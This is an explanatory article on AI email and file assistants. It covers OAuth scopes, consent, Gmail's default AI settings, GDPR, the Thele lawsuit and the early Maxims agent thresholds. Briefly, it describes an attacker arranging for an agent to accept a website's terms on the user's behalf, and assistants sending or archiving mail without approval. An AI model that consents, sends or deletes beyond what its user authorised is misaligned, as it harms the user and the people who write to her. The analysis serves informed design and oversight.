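# Personal AI assistants that act on email and files: user consent, learned preferences and delegated authority

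## What these assistants do and what a user grants them

A personal AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks in someone's email, files and other accounts. It can sort incoming mail, draft replies and sometimes send them, and move or delete documents. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, became able to send and reply to Gmail messages in August 2026, as Hawkins reported in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (2026). In September, OpenAI introduced "dots", assistants inside ChatGPT that take on continuing responsibilities. By December it was offering them to Plus subscribers worldwide, with connections to Google, Microsoft and iCloud mail, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

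An assistant of this kind needs the user to grant it access to their accounts. It also needs some idea of what the user wants. Instructions supply only part of that, and the assistant has to infer the rest.

In an ordinary case, a woman connects her Gmail account and Google Drive to an assistant and asks it to clear out the newsletters, draft replies to anything that needs one, and tidy the folder with the house papers. She doesn't say whether "clear out" means archive or delete, or whether "tidy" means rename, move, merge or throw away, and most people wouldn't either.

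### One message, from arrival to action

Her assistant reaches the mailbox through a connector, which links it to an outside account. Google runs a Gmail connector that other companies' AI programs, including Claude, can use. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for AI programs to call outside services, and offers a fixed list of commands, known as tools. Google's setup guide, *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, gives the example of a user asking about a colleague's last email. The program calls `search_threads` to find the conversation and `get_thread` to fetch its text, then writes a summary.

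Suppose her daughter's swimming club sends its monthly bulletin. It looks like a newsletter, but in the third paragraph the club asks parents to confirm a place by Friday.

The assistant first fetches the message, either because the user asks or because new mail triggers a task. ChatGPT users can create tasks that respond to incoming Gmail messages and filter them by sender or subject, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. When the assistant reads the text, a copy leaves the mailbox. Anthropic stores what Claude retrieves on its servers along with the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, and the user can remove it by deleting the chat.

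The next task is triage, which means sorting messages into those that need attention, those that can wait and those that can be cleared from the inbox. OpenAI's sample requests for Gmail include one for the five conversations that need attention today, with an explanation of each one's urgency. The model judges this from the sender, the wording and any other information it has. That may include its memory, the notes it keeps about the user between sessions, which might record that she usually archives club mail unread.

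The assistant then chooses an action. Archiving is technically simple. Airbyte, which makes software connectors, describes it as removing the message's INBOX label. Google's list has no archive tool, so an assistant would presumably use one of the tools that remove labels.

Finally, the assistant either acts or first asks the user to approve the particular action, which is called an approval request. Products differ in when they make one. Claude asks by default before it sends, except in a setting called Auto mode. Google's connector can also make its own request before sensitive steps, and Google's examples of these include sending mail and trashing files but not relabelling a message. If the assistant archives the bulletin without asking, Friday passes and the girl loses her place, even though every step ran without a technical fault.

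### What the consent screen covers

The connector gets into the account through OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one program act in a person's account on another service without holding the password. In Google's description, the app sends a request that names one or more scopes, the technical permissions it wants. The user signs in, and Google asks whether she will grant them, a step it calls "user consent". If she agrees to at least one permission, the app receives an access token, a digital key that works only for the operations and data within the granted scopes. Her agreement on this screen may not meet the separate tests for valid consent in data protection law.

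Google publishes the list of Gmail scopes for developers. The middle column below gives Google's wording for the scopes most relevant to a mail assistant.

| Scope | Google's description | Can it archive a newsletter? |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | "View your email messages and settings." | No |
| `gmail.labels` | "See and edit your email labels." | No; it covers the labels themselves, without moving messages |
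| `gmail.send` | "Send email on your behalf." | No |
| `gmail.compose` | "Manage drafts and send emails." | No |
| `gmail.modify` | "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account." | Yes, and any other message too |
| Full access | "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail." | Yes, and it can erase the message for good |

A user who wants an assistant only to archive her newsletters has to grant it at least `gmail.modify`. That scope also lets the assistant read, send, move, trash and label email, according to a comparison table in *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, documentation from the software vendor EmailEngine. No Gmail scope can be limited by sender, subject line or kind of message, so she cannot use scopes to restrict the assistant to newsletters. Another scope lets an app see only labels and headers, not message bodies. That would probably be enough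 to recognise most newsletters, but an app with only that scope could not act on them.

Descriptions of the same scope have also differed. Google's *GmailScopes*, an older reference for programmers, describes `gmail.modify` as "View and modify but not delete your email" and does not mention sending.

Gmail has some narrower scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside the mailbox, but these work only while the user has the add-on running or interacts with it, so they don't suit an assistant that sorts mail overnight. Google Drive is more flexible. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* includes among its examples a scope for managing specific Drive files, so an app can in principle request access to the house papers without access to the rest of the Drive.

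According to the same guide, when an app asks for several permissions beyond basic sign-in, Google shows a checkbox for each, so a user can accept calendar access and decline mail access. When the app asks for only one, there is no checkbox, and she accepts or declines the request. In both cases, she can't grant only part of a scope. A company administrator approving ChatGPT's access to Microsoft accounts has less choice, because the approval screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar app for ChatGPT*.

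Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez, engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describe the same problem on their own platform in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*. An MCP connector may request a broad set of permissions because an agent could in theory use all of them, but the engineers believe most users would not want an agent to have that much. They give no data for this belief, though it seems a safe one. Their remedy lets app developers mark some scopes as optional so that users can untick them, but the consent screen still grants the full set by default.

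A connector may do less than its scopes allow. An August 2026 version of Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools for searching, reading, drafting and labelling mail, and none for sending it. Yet one of the two scopes it required, `gmail.compose`, covers sending. By late November Google listed thirty tools, including send, reply, forward and trash, and also required `gmail.modify`. Anyone who had connected in August with the scopes the guide then required had therefore authorised an app to send mail months before this connector could do so. The tool list limits what the connector can do, but Google sets that list and can change it without the user's further consent if her existing scopes cover the change.

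### The ladder of actions

The actions open to an assistant differ in how far they reach other people and in how easily the user can reverse them.

| Action | Effect on other people | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | None directly | Nothing to restore, but copies may remain in chats and memory |
| Label | None | Remove the label |
| Archive | None at once, though a sender may wait for an answer | Return the message to the inbox |
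| Draft | None until somebody sends it | Rewrite or discard it |
| Send | The recipient has the message and may act on it | Google's connector has no recall tool; the user can only send a correction |
| Delete | Usually none for mail; possibly several people for a shared file | Restore from trash for a limited time; after permanent deletion, no undo |

The order is rough, because sending affects other people most, while permanent deletion is the hardest to reverse and may affect only the user. An instruction such as "clear out" also doesn't specify whether to move mail to the trash or delete it permanently. Mail in the trash can be recovered for 30 days, according to Nylas' vendor guide *Gmail API batch delete*, and Google's connector for AI agents has tools for taking messages back out. Permanent deletion skips the trash. In *Method*, the reference entry for that command, Google warns developers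 that the operation "cannot be undone" and advises them to use the trash instead. The command requires the full-access scope, and a related one can erase up to 1,000 messages in a single request. Google's connector has no tool for permanent deletion, which seems sensible.

An action is "easily undone" only if someone notices it in time. Returning the swimming bulletin to the inbox takes a second, but the mother has to know before Friday that it is missing. If nobody misses a trashed message for five weeks, the 30-day period for recovering it has already passed.

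Asking an assistant to draft an email can look the same to the user as asking it to send one. A user who types "reply to the plumber" may expect a draft, but 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* points out that such a request can now send a response the user has never seen. According to Anthropic's guide, this can happen only in Auto mode or on business accounts whose owners permit it.

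As with email, some actions on files are more consequential than others, and more people can be affected. Claude's Drive connector can create folders and upload, share, move and trash files. Sharing a file with the wrong person is more like sending an email than filing one, because the user can withdraw access later but the person may already have read the file. If the assistant moves a document out of a folder that a family or team uses, the others may have to search for it.

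A mail filter is a rule in the mailbox itself that handles later messages as they arrive, and it doesn't fit on any rung. Google's connector has a tool for creating one. If the assistant wrongly decides to archive one bulletin from the swimming club and sets up a filter to archive everything from the club, later bulletins will be wrongly archived too.

### Three sources of preferences

When an assistant decides whether to archive or trash an email, or whether to write a warm reply or a short one, it can draw on rules the user has stated, notes in its memory, and inferences from her behaviour.

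Stated rules are the easiest to check. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that users of OpenAI's dots can add their own rules about which actions require approval to the built-in ones. If a user writes "never archive anything from the school" and the assistant breaks that rule, both she and the company can see that it did. But the rule doesn't cover email from a swimming club she became involved with after writing it.

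Memory carries information from one session to the next. OpenAI recommends it for recurring context, such as the user's role, common projects and preferences, and advises against saving one-off details. Besides recording what the user said, ChatGPT writes a profile partly from inference, according to Caswell's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. OpenAI says the profile's summary page may not show all of it. Caswell notes that users can spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, whereas a wrong assumption by the system is much harder to see and continues to affect later answers. Connected accounts can also add to the profile. OpenAI says that with memory on, ChatGPT may use eligible information from Gmail or Drive to personalise its responses, and that disconnecting the account does not automatically delete memories already saved.

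An assistant can infer a user's preferences from behaviour, without the user stating them. Google designed Gmail's "Help Me Write" feature to learn a user's writing style, according to The Independent's *Gmail's new AI features, turning it into a personal assistant* (January 2026). OpenAI promises that dots "learn what matters to you". The evidence is what the user opens, ignores, edits and deletes, but each of these actions has several possible explanations. A user who leaves six swimming club bulletins unopened may have no interest in the club, or her husband may have dealt with it until now.

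An assistant still produces something when it has no information. Hawkins mentions a user whose Claude-written emails ended with "cheers", a sign-off the user had never used, and attributes it to the model's training. This is one anecdote about a trivial error, which the user could catch because it was visible in the email. A wrong assumption about which senders matter would not show in the text of a reply.

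### One consent and many actions

Delegated authority here means the set of actions an assistant may take for the user without asking again. It is, or should be, smaller than the set of actions the scopes make possible. Google keeps a record of the scopes, but there is usually no such record of the delegated authority. It depends on the product's default rules, the user's instructions, any standing permissions (approvals the user gave once for all later actions of the same kind) and whatever the assistant infers from these.

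Access tokens expire quickly, but consent to the scopes lasts because an app can hold a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without showing the user the consent screen again. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a vendor's summary of Google's rules, lists the ways a refresh token can stop working, including revocation by the user, six months without use, and a password change if the token includes Gmail scopes. An assistant that checks the mailbox every day never reaches the six-month limit. If the woman in the example receives fifty messages a day, the assistant will have handled about 9,000 of them after six months, though she will have seen only one consent screen.

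In all of these products, the user agrees once, in terms as broad as "read, compose, and send", and the assistant then makes thousands of particular choices about her club, her plumber and her landlord. Approval requests narrow the gap between that broad consent and those choices, because each request covers a specific message and recipient. They also take up her attention, so companies have a reason to reduce them. OpenAI advertises the December version of dots as less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given, while still checking before important actions. The assistant must then judge what she has already permitted. If she approved a reply last week accepting the plumber's price, for example, it must decide whether that approval extends to his revised quote today. The `gmail.modify` scope permits the reply in either case.

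## Gmail's AI features: what is on by default and what counts as consent

Anyone who connects an outside assistant to Gmail sees at least one consent screen. Google's own AI features don't need one, because Google already holds the mail. Whether they run depends on the account's settings, which appear to be on by default in much of the world.

### What Google launched in January 2026

Google's launch post, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, divides the new features among three groups of users. Many of the features are built on the company's Gemini 3 model. Everyone got summaries of long conversations; Help Me Write, which drafts or polishes an email; and Suggested Replies, which offers one-click answers in the user's own style. Paying subscribers also got a proofreading tool and the ability to ask their inbox questions, such as which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year. Only selected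 testers got AI Inbox, which picks out important messages based partly on whom the user writes to. The rollout began in the United States, in English. In February, Barnes (2026), Google's head of product for Gmail, announced that some of the features were coming to business customers.

These features read and draft email, but none of them sends, archives or deletes anything, so the user still decides what goes out. A poor summary does less damage than a wrongly deleted message, though it can still mislead someone who doesn't open the original.

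The features also differ in how they start. Help Me Write runs only when the user clicks it, and inbox answers appear only when she asks a question. The free summaries and suggested replies appear without a request, so a user who dislikes them has to turn them off. *Google announces AI Overviews in Gmail search, experimental AI-organized inbox* reports that AI Inbox will be optional, but suggests it could become the default view.

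### The "smart features" switches

The controls are older than the January launch. Google calls them "smart features" settings, and each of the three works independently. The table is based on Google's help page.

| Setting | What the user agrees to | Examples of what she loses when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Chat and Meet | Google uses content and activity in these three products to personalise them | Smart Compose, which suggests text as she types; summary cards for orders |
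| Google Workspace | Google uses content across Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other office products to personalise all of them | Gemini in Workspace; flights from Gmail appearing in Calendar |
| Other Google products | Google uses the same content elsewhere | Restaurant bookings in Maps; tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet |

All three are off by default in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. This implies that they are on by default elsewhere, and *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, by the technology blogger Brinkmann (2025), reports that this is true in some places. Brinkmann also found them on in one of his own accounts, despite Google's stated default for the EU. This is weak evidence because it is only one account, and he may have accepted the features years earlier and forgotten.

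The security company Malwarebytes was confused too, and had to correct its report on the subject. *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* describes users who found the settings on without having chosen them, and notes that this conflicted with Google's help page. The two accounts may be compatible, because the "off" default Google describes applies only in the four regions.

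Defaults for business accounts depend on the region of the company's domain. According to an older Google help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, if a European or Japanese administrator left the choice open, each user had to choose in a pop-up window. That pop-up was Gmail's closest equivalent to the consent screen an outside assistant has to show.

Brinkmann says that Google built Gemini into Gmail's existing smart features during 2025, so a user who turns it off also loses other features. Kyoto University's *What are smart features in Gmail?*, a help page for its staff and students, lists automatic sorting of mail into categories, reminders about neglected messages, high-priority notifications, package tracking and search suggestions among the features the settings control, and most of these are older than Gemini.

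Google says that certain features with their own on-off settings remain available when smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet are off. An older version of its help page gave conversation summaries as an example, and said that these features did not use opted-out users' data to improve the models behind them. Under that arrangement, at least, a user who turned off smart features to get rid of summaries could lose her sorted inbox and still see summaries until she found the separate setting.

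### The GDPR test, applied to one switch

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has kept its own version. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to show that the person consented, and it must make the request in plain language and keep it distinct from other matters. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

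Suppose the woman with the swimming club bulletins lives in Dublin and turns on the Gmail, Chat and Meet switch because she wants her mail sorted into categories.

Her consent is probably unambiguous, because she ticked the box herself. Leaving a default-on switch alone would not be unambiguous consent, because somebody who has never opened her settings has expressed no wish. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, say that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes are not consent, and the EU's Court of Justice applied the same rule to a pre-ticked cookie box in Planet49 in 2019. This rule probably explains most of the regional pattern in Gmail's defaults, although Japan has its own law.

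Whether she gave her consent freely depends on what she would have lost by refusing. When Google introduced the choice, it promised in *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail* that people who declined could still use Gmail, so she would have kept her mailbox. But she would have lost the categories, which she could not accept without also accepting Smart Compose and the other features. The recitals presume that consent is not free if a person can't agree separately to different operations where separate agreement would be appropriate. Sorting mail and suggesting sentences seem separate enough for that presumption to apply, though Google could answer that both are ordinary parts of a modern mail program.

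Specificity is the hardest part of the test for a switch like this to meet. KPMG's consultancy page *Agentic AI in retail* describes "bundled consent" as a single option covering several separate purposes. Google's defence would be that each switch has one purpose. The stated purpose of the Gmail, Chat and Meet switch is to provide features that personalise the user's experience in those products. Almost any future feature would fit that description, which suggests it is too broad to count as one purpose.

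The same looseness makes it hard to say that she was informed. If she agreed in 2021 to package tracking and suggested phrases, she could not have known that Google would later add a large language model under the same heading. Google might reply that people consent to purposes, not to particular software. That is a fair reading of the law, but it applies only if the purpose was described clearly enough to inform her. The Gmail connector in the previous section is a similar case, because Google added a send tool that fell within permissions some users had already granted.

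She can withdraw consent by unticking the box, and Google then stops using her content for the features that the box controls. If she also turned on the Workspace and other-product switches, she has to turn those off on a second settings page. Google warns that what it has learned from improving its features may persist after she turns those features off, so withdrawal is less complete than she might expect. Article 7 doesn't make earlier processing unlawful when consent ends, so the warning doesn't imply a breach.

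On this reading, the European version of the switch does well at requiring an affirmative act and fairly well at allowing withdrawal, but it could be challenged on specificity. A regulator or court could disagree, particularly if it accepted "personalisation" as a single purpose.

Consent is only one of six lawful bases in Article 6. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data for its own reasons unless the person's interests outweigh them. Google relies on consent to personalise Gmail and, once a user has turned on any of the switches, on legitimate interests to improve the features. It therefore also uses data from the woman in Dublin to improve the features, without needing her consent for that use. An outside assistant might rely on its contract with her when she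 asks it to summarise a thread.

Processing health and other sensitive data requires a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, and mailboxes contain a lot of such data. Google itself gives a dentist reminder as an example of what AI Inbox might put at the top. If Google relied on consent to process this data, it would need the user's explicit consent, and it is doubtful that a general switch labelled "smart features" would obtain it.

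### What regulators said about agents in 2026

On 8 January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out open-ended tasks. ICO staff warned of new risks, including that companies might define purposes too broadly to accommodate general-purpose agents, and that agents might process more personal information than a task needs. They were also concerned about personal assistants because these gather so much of one person's information in one place. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), a legal blog's summary, adds the temptation to grant agents "unfettered access to data and systems". These early views are not binding, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report states it is not guidance. In the ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), William Malcolm, its executive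 director for regulatory risk, promised to work with developers through the year so that they understand what the law requires.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, is guidance for organisations. It excludes domestic use, so it applies to a household's mail assistant only by analogy. Where processing relies on consent, it recommends that people be able to give, change or withdraw that consent while an agent is working through a long chain of steps. The agency suggests dividing consent by category of data, type of processing and recipient, and in some cases using lists of what a person allows and forbids. Such a list could stop an assistant from accessing any message from the user's doctor, which no Gmail scope can do.

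The AEPD also considers agents that give consent themselves. An assistant that follows a link to a news site might accept the site's terms for the user, either by mistake or because an attacker arranged it. The agency would accept new relationships formed this way only if the user is not mistaken about whom she is dealing with and the agent cannot consent automatically without some control. Otherwise, opting in to the assistant once could lead to a series of agreements with companies the user has never heard of.

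The AEPD gives the example of an agent that takes in unchecked email, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and replies automatically. It says organisations should not allow this combination and should remove at least one of the three powers or replace it with a safeguard such as human supervision. The combination is a security risk even if the user has agreed to it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in March that they are responsible if an AI agent they use breaks the law (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *Free agent?*, a commentary by the law firm Ashurst. The CMA's guidance covers agents that deal with a business's customers, not a customer's own assistant. On 30 October the CMA, the ICO and the regulators for finance and communications published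 a joint statement on an economy with AI agents. According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, the joint statement sets out how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together as use of these agents grows.

### Thele v. Google

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's consent test, so users challenged Gmail's defaults in court there mainly as unlawful access to communications. Two Google users filed a proposed class action, *Thele v. Google*, in the Northern District of California on 11 November 2025. According to *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After 'Secretly' Turning On Gemini AI*, they alleged that Google had "secretly" turned on Gemini for all users of Gmail, Chat and Meet. They said that Gemini had previously been opt-in, and that after the change it tracked private communications unless users found the setting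 and disabled it. They sued under several laws, including California's wiretapping and computer-access laws and the federal Stored Communications Act.

Google denied wrongdoing and in January 2026 asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, the company argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged that they had suffered harm or that anyone had accessed their data.

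Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July. Her most important point, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), was that the two users had not claimed that Gemini's tracking had affected their own data. They had described what Gemini could read but had not identified anything it had read. This did not amount to the concrete injury a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. Wen, a litigation lawyer writing on the blog *Inside Class Actions*, reports that the plaintiffs also could not get an order against future conduct, partly because they could remove any risk to themselves by turning the feature off.

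Judge Wise ruled that these two people had not shown an injury, but she did not decide whether leaving a default in place amounts to consent. Her demand is also hard for an ordinary user to meet, because Google knows which messages Gemini has processed and the user sees only an occasional summary. A user who had kept a summary of one of her own conversations, though, could presumably have filed a more specific complaint.

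The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. In the amended version, they allege that Google turned the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). At the end of September, Google asked the court to end the case permanently, and no ruling had been reported when Bowie described the request in *Google Looks To Toss 'Implausible' Amended AI Spying Action* (2026). Google now also argues that its privacy policy allows it to collect this data automatically.

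That argument makes consent an issue in the case again, because it treats acceptance of a general policy as permission for a particular use. In June, another California judge was not persuaded by a related defence in a case about data collection in Google's Chrome browser. The judge found that Google had not shown, at that early stage, that users had consented (Mealey's, *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026). The facts and the product differ, so the Chrome decision is a weak guide to how *Thele* will end.

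### The people on the other end

A mailbox consists largely of other people's writing. The woman's mail includes messages from the swimming club's secretary, the plumber and the landlord, none of whom has seen the settings for Gmail's AI features. According to the AEPD, an agent can extend an organisation's data processing to people whose data the organisation had no reason to handle.

Under the GDPR, each person consents to the use of data about herself, so a Gmail user cannot consent for the people who write to her. A sister who writes to her about a divorce has not agreed to anything with Google. The user is mostly exempt from the law because it does not cover purely personal or household activity, but that exemption does not extend to the company that provides the tools. For correspondents' data, the company will usually have to rely on legitimate interests, which means weighing its reasons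 for using the data against their interests. When Google explains the interests behind its improvement of smart features, it mentions its own interests, those of its users and a public benefit from research. It does not mention the sister's interest in keeping her message between two people.

Another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, may be stricter. It protects the confidentiality of communications and generally forbids surveillance of them without the consent of "the users concerned", which, read literally, includes the sender. If regulators enforced this reading against every feature that processes a message, they might also restrict useful services such as search, so they would have to draw a line somewhere between finding a word in a message and building a picture of the person who wrote it. AI Inbox is closer to the second, since it can infer relationships from what messages contain.

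In 2013 a US judge, Lucy Koh, let a case over Gmail's keyword scanning go forward, as Robertson reported in *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning*. Some of the plaintiffs had no Gmail account, and Koh did not accept that they had agreed to the scanning merely by writing to people who did. The following year she refused to let the plaintiffs proceed as a class, largely because whether someone had known about the scanning and consented to it would differ from person to person. People who had written to Gmail users kept a legal claim but no longer had a practical way to bring it together.

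Judge Wise observed that the users who sued in *Thele* could protect themselves by disabling the feature, but a correspondent like the plumber has no setting that does this. His only certain protection is to stop emailing customers who use Gmail, which would probably harm him more than the feature does.

### How much a default decides

Experiments on privacy choices suggest that defaults matter a great deal, though they would hardly matter if most people chose their settings carefully. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) gave people an online health survey followed by an empty tick box about further surveys. In one group, where ticking the box meant "notify me", 48% ended up on the contact list, compared with 96% in another group, where it meant "do not notify me". The wording changed together with the default, but a second experiment separated the two and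 found that each had its own effect.

Later researchers tested cookie notices, where the choice is closer to the one Gmail offers. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. With nothing selected in advance, about one visitor in a thousand agreed to everything. In a field experiment with 40 participants, reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020), removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and adding more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

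These figures are not enough to predict how many people would turn on Gmail's summaries if they were off by default. More people would probably accept summaries than cookies, because cookies mostly benefit the website and its advertisers, whereas a summary helps the reader. But the experiments do show that the number of people who leave a setting at its default is a poor measure of how many want it.

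There is still a reasonable case for having these features on by default. Google says Gmail has three billion users, and many of them will never open the settings page. If the features were opt-in, most of the benefit would go to people who already enjoy adjusting software, and an elderly user who would like summaries might never learn that they exist. Spam filtering already reads every message by default, and few people would want to have to turn it on themselves. The summaries and suggested replies that appear unprompted are also free and easy to ignore, and a user who dislikes them can turn them off in a minute or two.

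The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because the switch also controls sorting and reminders, so a user who turns it off loses services she may have relied on for years. She also has to know that it is on. A summary at the top of a conversation is at least visible, but she gets no comparable signal when Google uses her mail to personalise a different product. The argument from spam filtering is also limited, because almost everybody wants spam filtered, while people differ widely on whether they want a language model reading emails from their family.

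On balance, the default is easier to defend for the visible features inside Gmail than for the two switches that carry mail content into other products. Google could meet much of the remaining objection by putting a separate control for Gemini next to the first summary a user sees. She could then refuse Gemini and keep her sorted inbox, though the plumber would still have no say.

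## Maxims and Lookout: early rules for when a mail assistant should act or ask

An assistant that can do more than summarise messages needs a rule for deciding, for each message, whether to act, ask first or do nothing. Two research projects in the 1990s proposed explicit rules for this and tried them on email.

### How Maxims chose an action

Maxims was a mail agent from Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, it worked with the mail program Eudora and could rank messages by sender. Maes made the case for such agents in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. At the time, users had to start every task themselves and monitor every event. Maes argued, in a passage quoted by Elon University, that this would have to change if untrained people were to use computers and networks effectively.

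One alternative was to let people write their own sorting rules. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, objected that this takes too much effort, because the user has to notice that a rule would help, write it in an abstract language and update it as her habits change. Their agents started with very little knowledge and learned by watching the user. Maes and Kozierok expected this to work only where a person's behaviour is repetitive and differs from other people's, which is true of much email.

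The agent first records what the user does. Each time she files or saves a message, it stores the action with a description of the situation, including the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line, and whether she has read or answered the message.

When a new message arrives, the agent calculates its distance from each stored case by adding up the distances between their features, giving more weight to features that have predicted the user's actions well. It then takes the closest few cases, five for example, and scores each action the user took in them by adding up 1/distance for the cases with that action.

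Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, work through a case that is hard for this method. The user files mail from David Fleming in a "David" folder and mail about the hockey pool in a "Hockey" folder. Now David Fleming writes about the hockey pool. The sender has a weight of 0.90 and the subject 0.88, and the four closest past messages are these:

| Past message | Where the user filed it | Distance | 1/distance |
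|---|---|---|---|
| David Fleming, "Habs" | David | 0.8714 | 1.1476 |
| David Fleming, "Hi" | David | 0.8892 | 1.1246 |
| Owen Barnhill, "Hockey pool" | Hockey | 0.9086 | 1.1006 |
| S. Fillmore, "Hockey pool" | Hockey | 0.9090 | 1.1001 |

"David" wins by 2.272 to 2.201, which is hardly a win at all. The agent therefore also computes a confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/N

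Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case that supports the chosen action, and n₁ is the number of close cases that support it. d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding distance and number for cases in which the user did something else, and N is the number of cases the agent looked at. For the hockey message, the result is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Finally, the agent compares its confidence with two thresholds, a lower one called "tell-me" and a higher one called "do-it". If its confidence is between the two, it suggests the action, which the user can accept or ignore. If its confidence is above "do-it", it acts without asking and adds the action to a report that the user can read at any time. According to Fleming and Cohen, if its confidence is below both thresholds, it consults other users' agents and does nothing if they can't help.

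The user sets both thresholds separately for each kind of action. Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse, so a user might choose 0.7 for filing a message and 0.99 for deleting one. Unlike the scopes on a Gmail consent screen, a "do-it" threshold is in effect a standing permission with a condition that the user can see and change.

The confidence figure measures how well the past cases agree, not the chance that the user wants the action. Suppose the woman with the swimming club bulletins has archived the last five unread. The sixth has the same sender and almost the same subject line, so its distance from those five is close to zero and the confidence is close to 1. The agent archives it without taking account of the Friday deadline, because the features that Maes and Kozierok list don't include the message body.

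### Trust that grows with experience

Maes compared the agent to a new personal assistant, who is not much use at first but takes over more work as he learns his employer's habits. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," she said in 1995, in remarks collected by Elon University. She accepted that agents would always make mistakes, because anyone who delegates a task, to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy.

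While the agent is still only making suggestions, the user sees what it would have done and can get an idea of how it decides. The agent can explain a suggestion by pointing to similar messages and what she did with them. If it gets something wrong, she can tell it not to do that again, or train it with a made-up example, such as a blank message from a particular sender that she drags into the right folder. Kozierok and Maes also built a version for scheduling meetings, and reported an experiment in which a group of these agents gradually became more helpful to their users.

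Gradual trust is a sensible way to introduce an assistant, and it gives the user more evidence than a consent screen does. But that evidence comes mostly from routine cases. A user who has seen the agent file two hundred newsletters correctly has good reason to let it file the next one, but little evidence of how it would handle a letter from her landlord. The thresholds vary by action, not by sender, so if she lowers the archiving threshold because of the newsletters, she also lowers it for her landlord's mail.

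Fleming and Cohen complained instead that the agents communicated too little. With a confidence as low as in the hockey example, Maxims would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice this and file the message herself. They proposed a third threshold, "bother". When two actions score almost equally, their agent calculates how much it would gain from asking her, taking into account how important the actions are and how often it has interrupted her lately. If the result exceeds her "bother" threshold, it asks. Otherwise it puts the question in a small box on the screen for her to open when she has time.

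After she answers, it proposes two versions of a rule, one for hockey messages from David Fleming and a broader one for hockey messages from anyone. She can accept, edit or reject either. This gives her a stated rule she can inspect, whereas Maxims would only have stored another example.

### Shneiderman's case for direct control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted that interfaces should be built around agents. In 1982 he had coined "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse it. He and Maes debated the question at two conferences in 1997. A press release from ACM (1997), the computing society behind the second conference, summarised his view that agents work autonomously but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

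In the excerpts published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman showed a program that displays thousands of films as points on a chart, which the user narrows down with sliders. The equivalent for mail might be a screen showing every newsletter of the past year grouped by sender, so that a user could select forty senders and archive all their newsletters at once. The user would finish quickly and know exactly what they had done.

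His deeper concern was that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages people to hold the computer responsible for failures, which he thought were always caused by a programmer or an operator. He also cited experience from cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators tend to switch off automatic systems they can't predict, sometimes just when those systems would have helped.

Maes answered that people don't want to do some jobs, however good the interface is. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she wouldn't repair it. She would leave the details to a mechanic and accept some loss of control, as long as the work was satisfactory. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had objected that agents make their users dumb. Maes agreed that this was partly true, since she would never learn about cars, but she would rather learn about other things.

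Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents need a good direct interface alongside them, and that users must be able to bypass the agent and understand what it does. Shneiderman said her closing slide might have been his own. He conceded "half a point" on programs that adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Maes and Kozierok had already cited him with approval in their 1993 paper for the view that users feel out of control when an agent is highly autonomous from the start.

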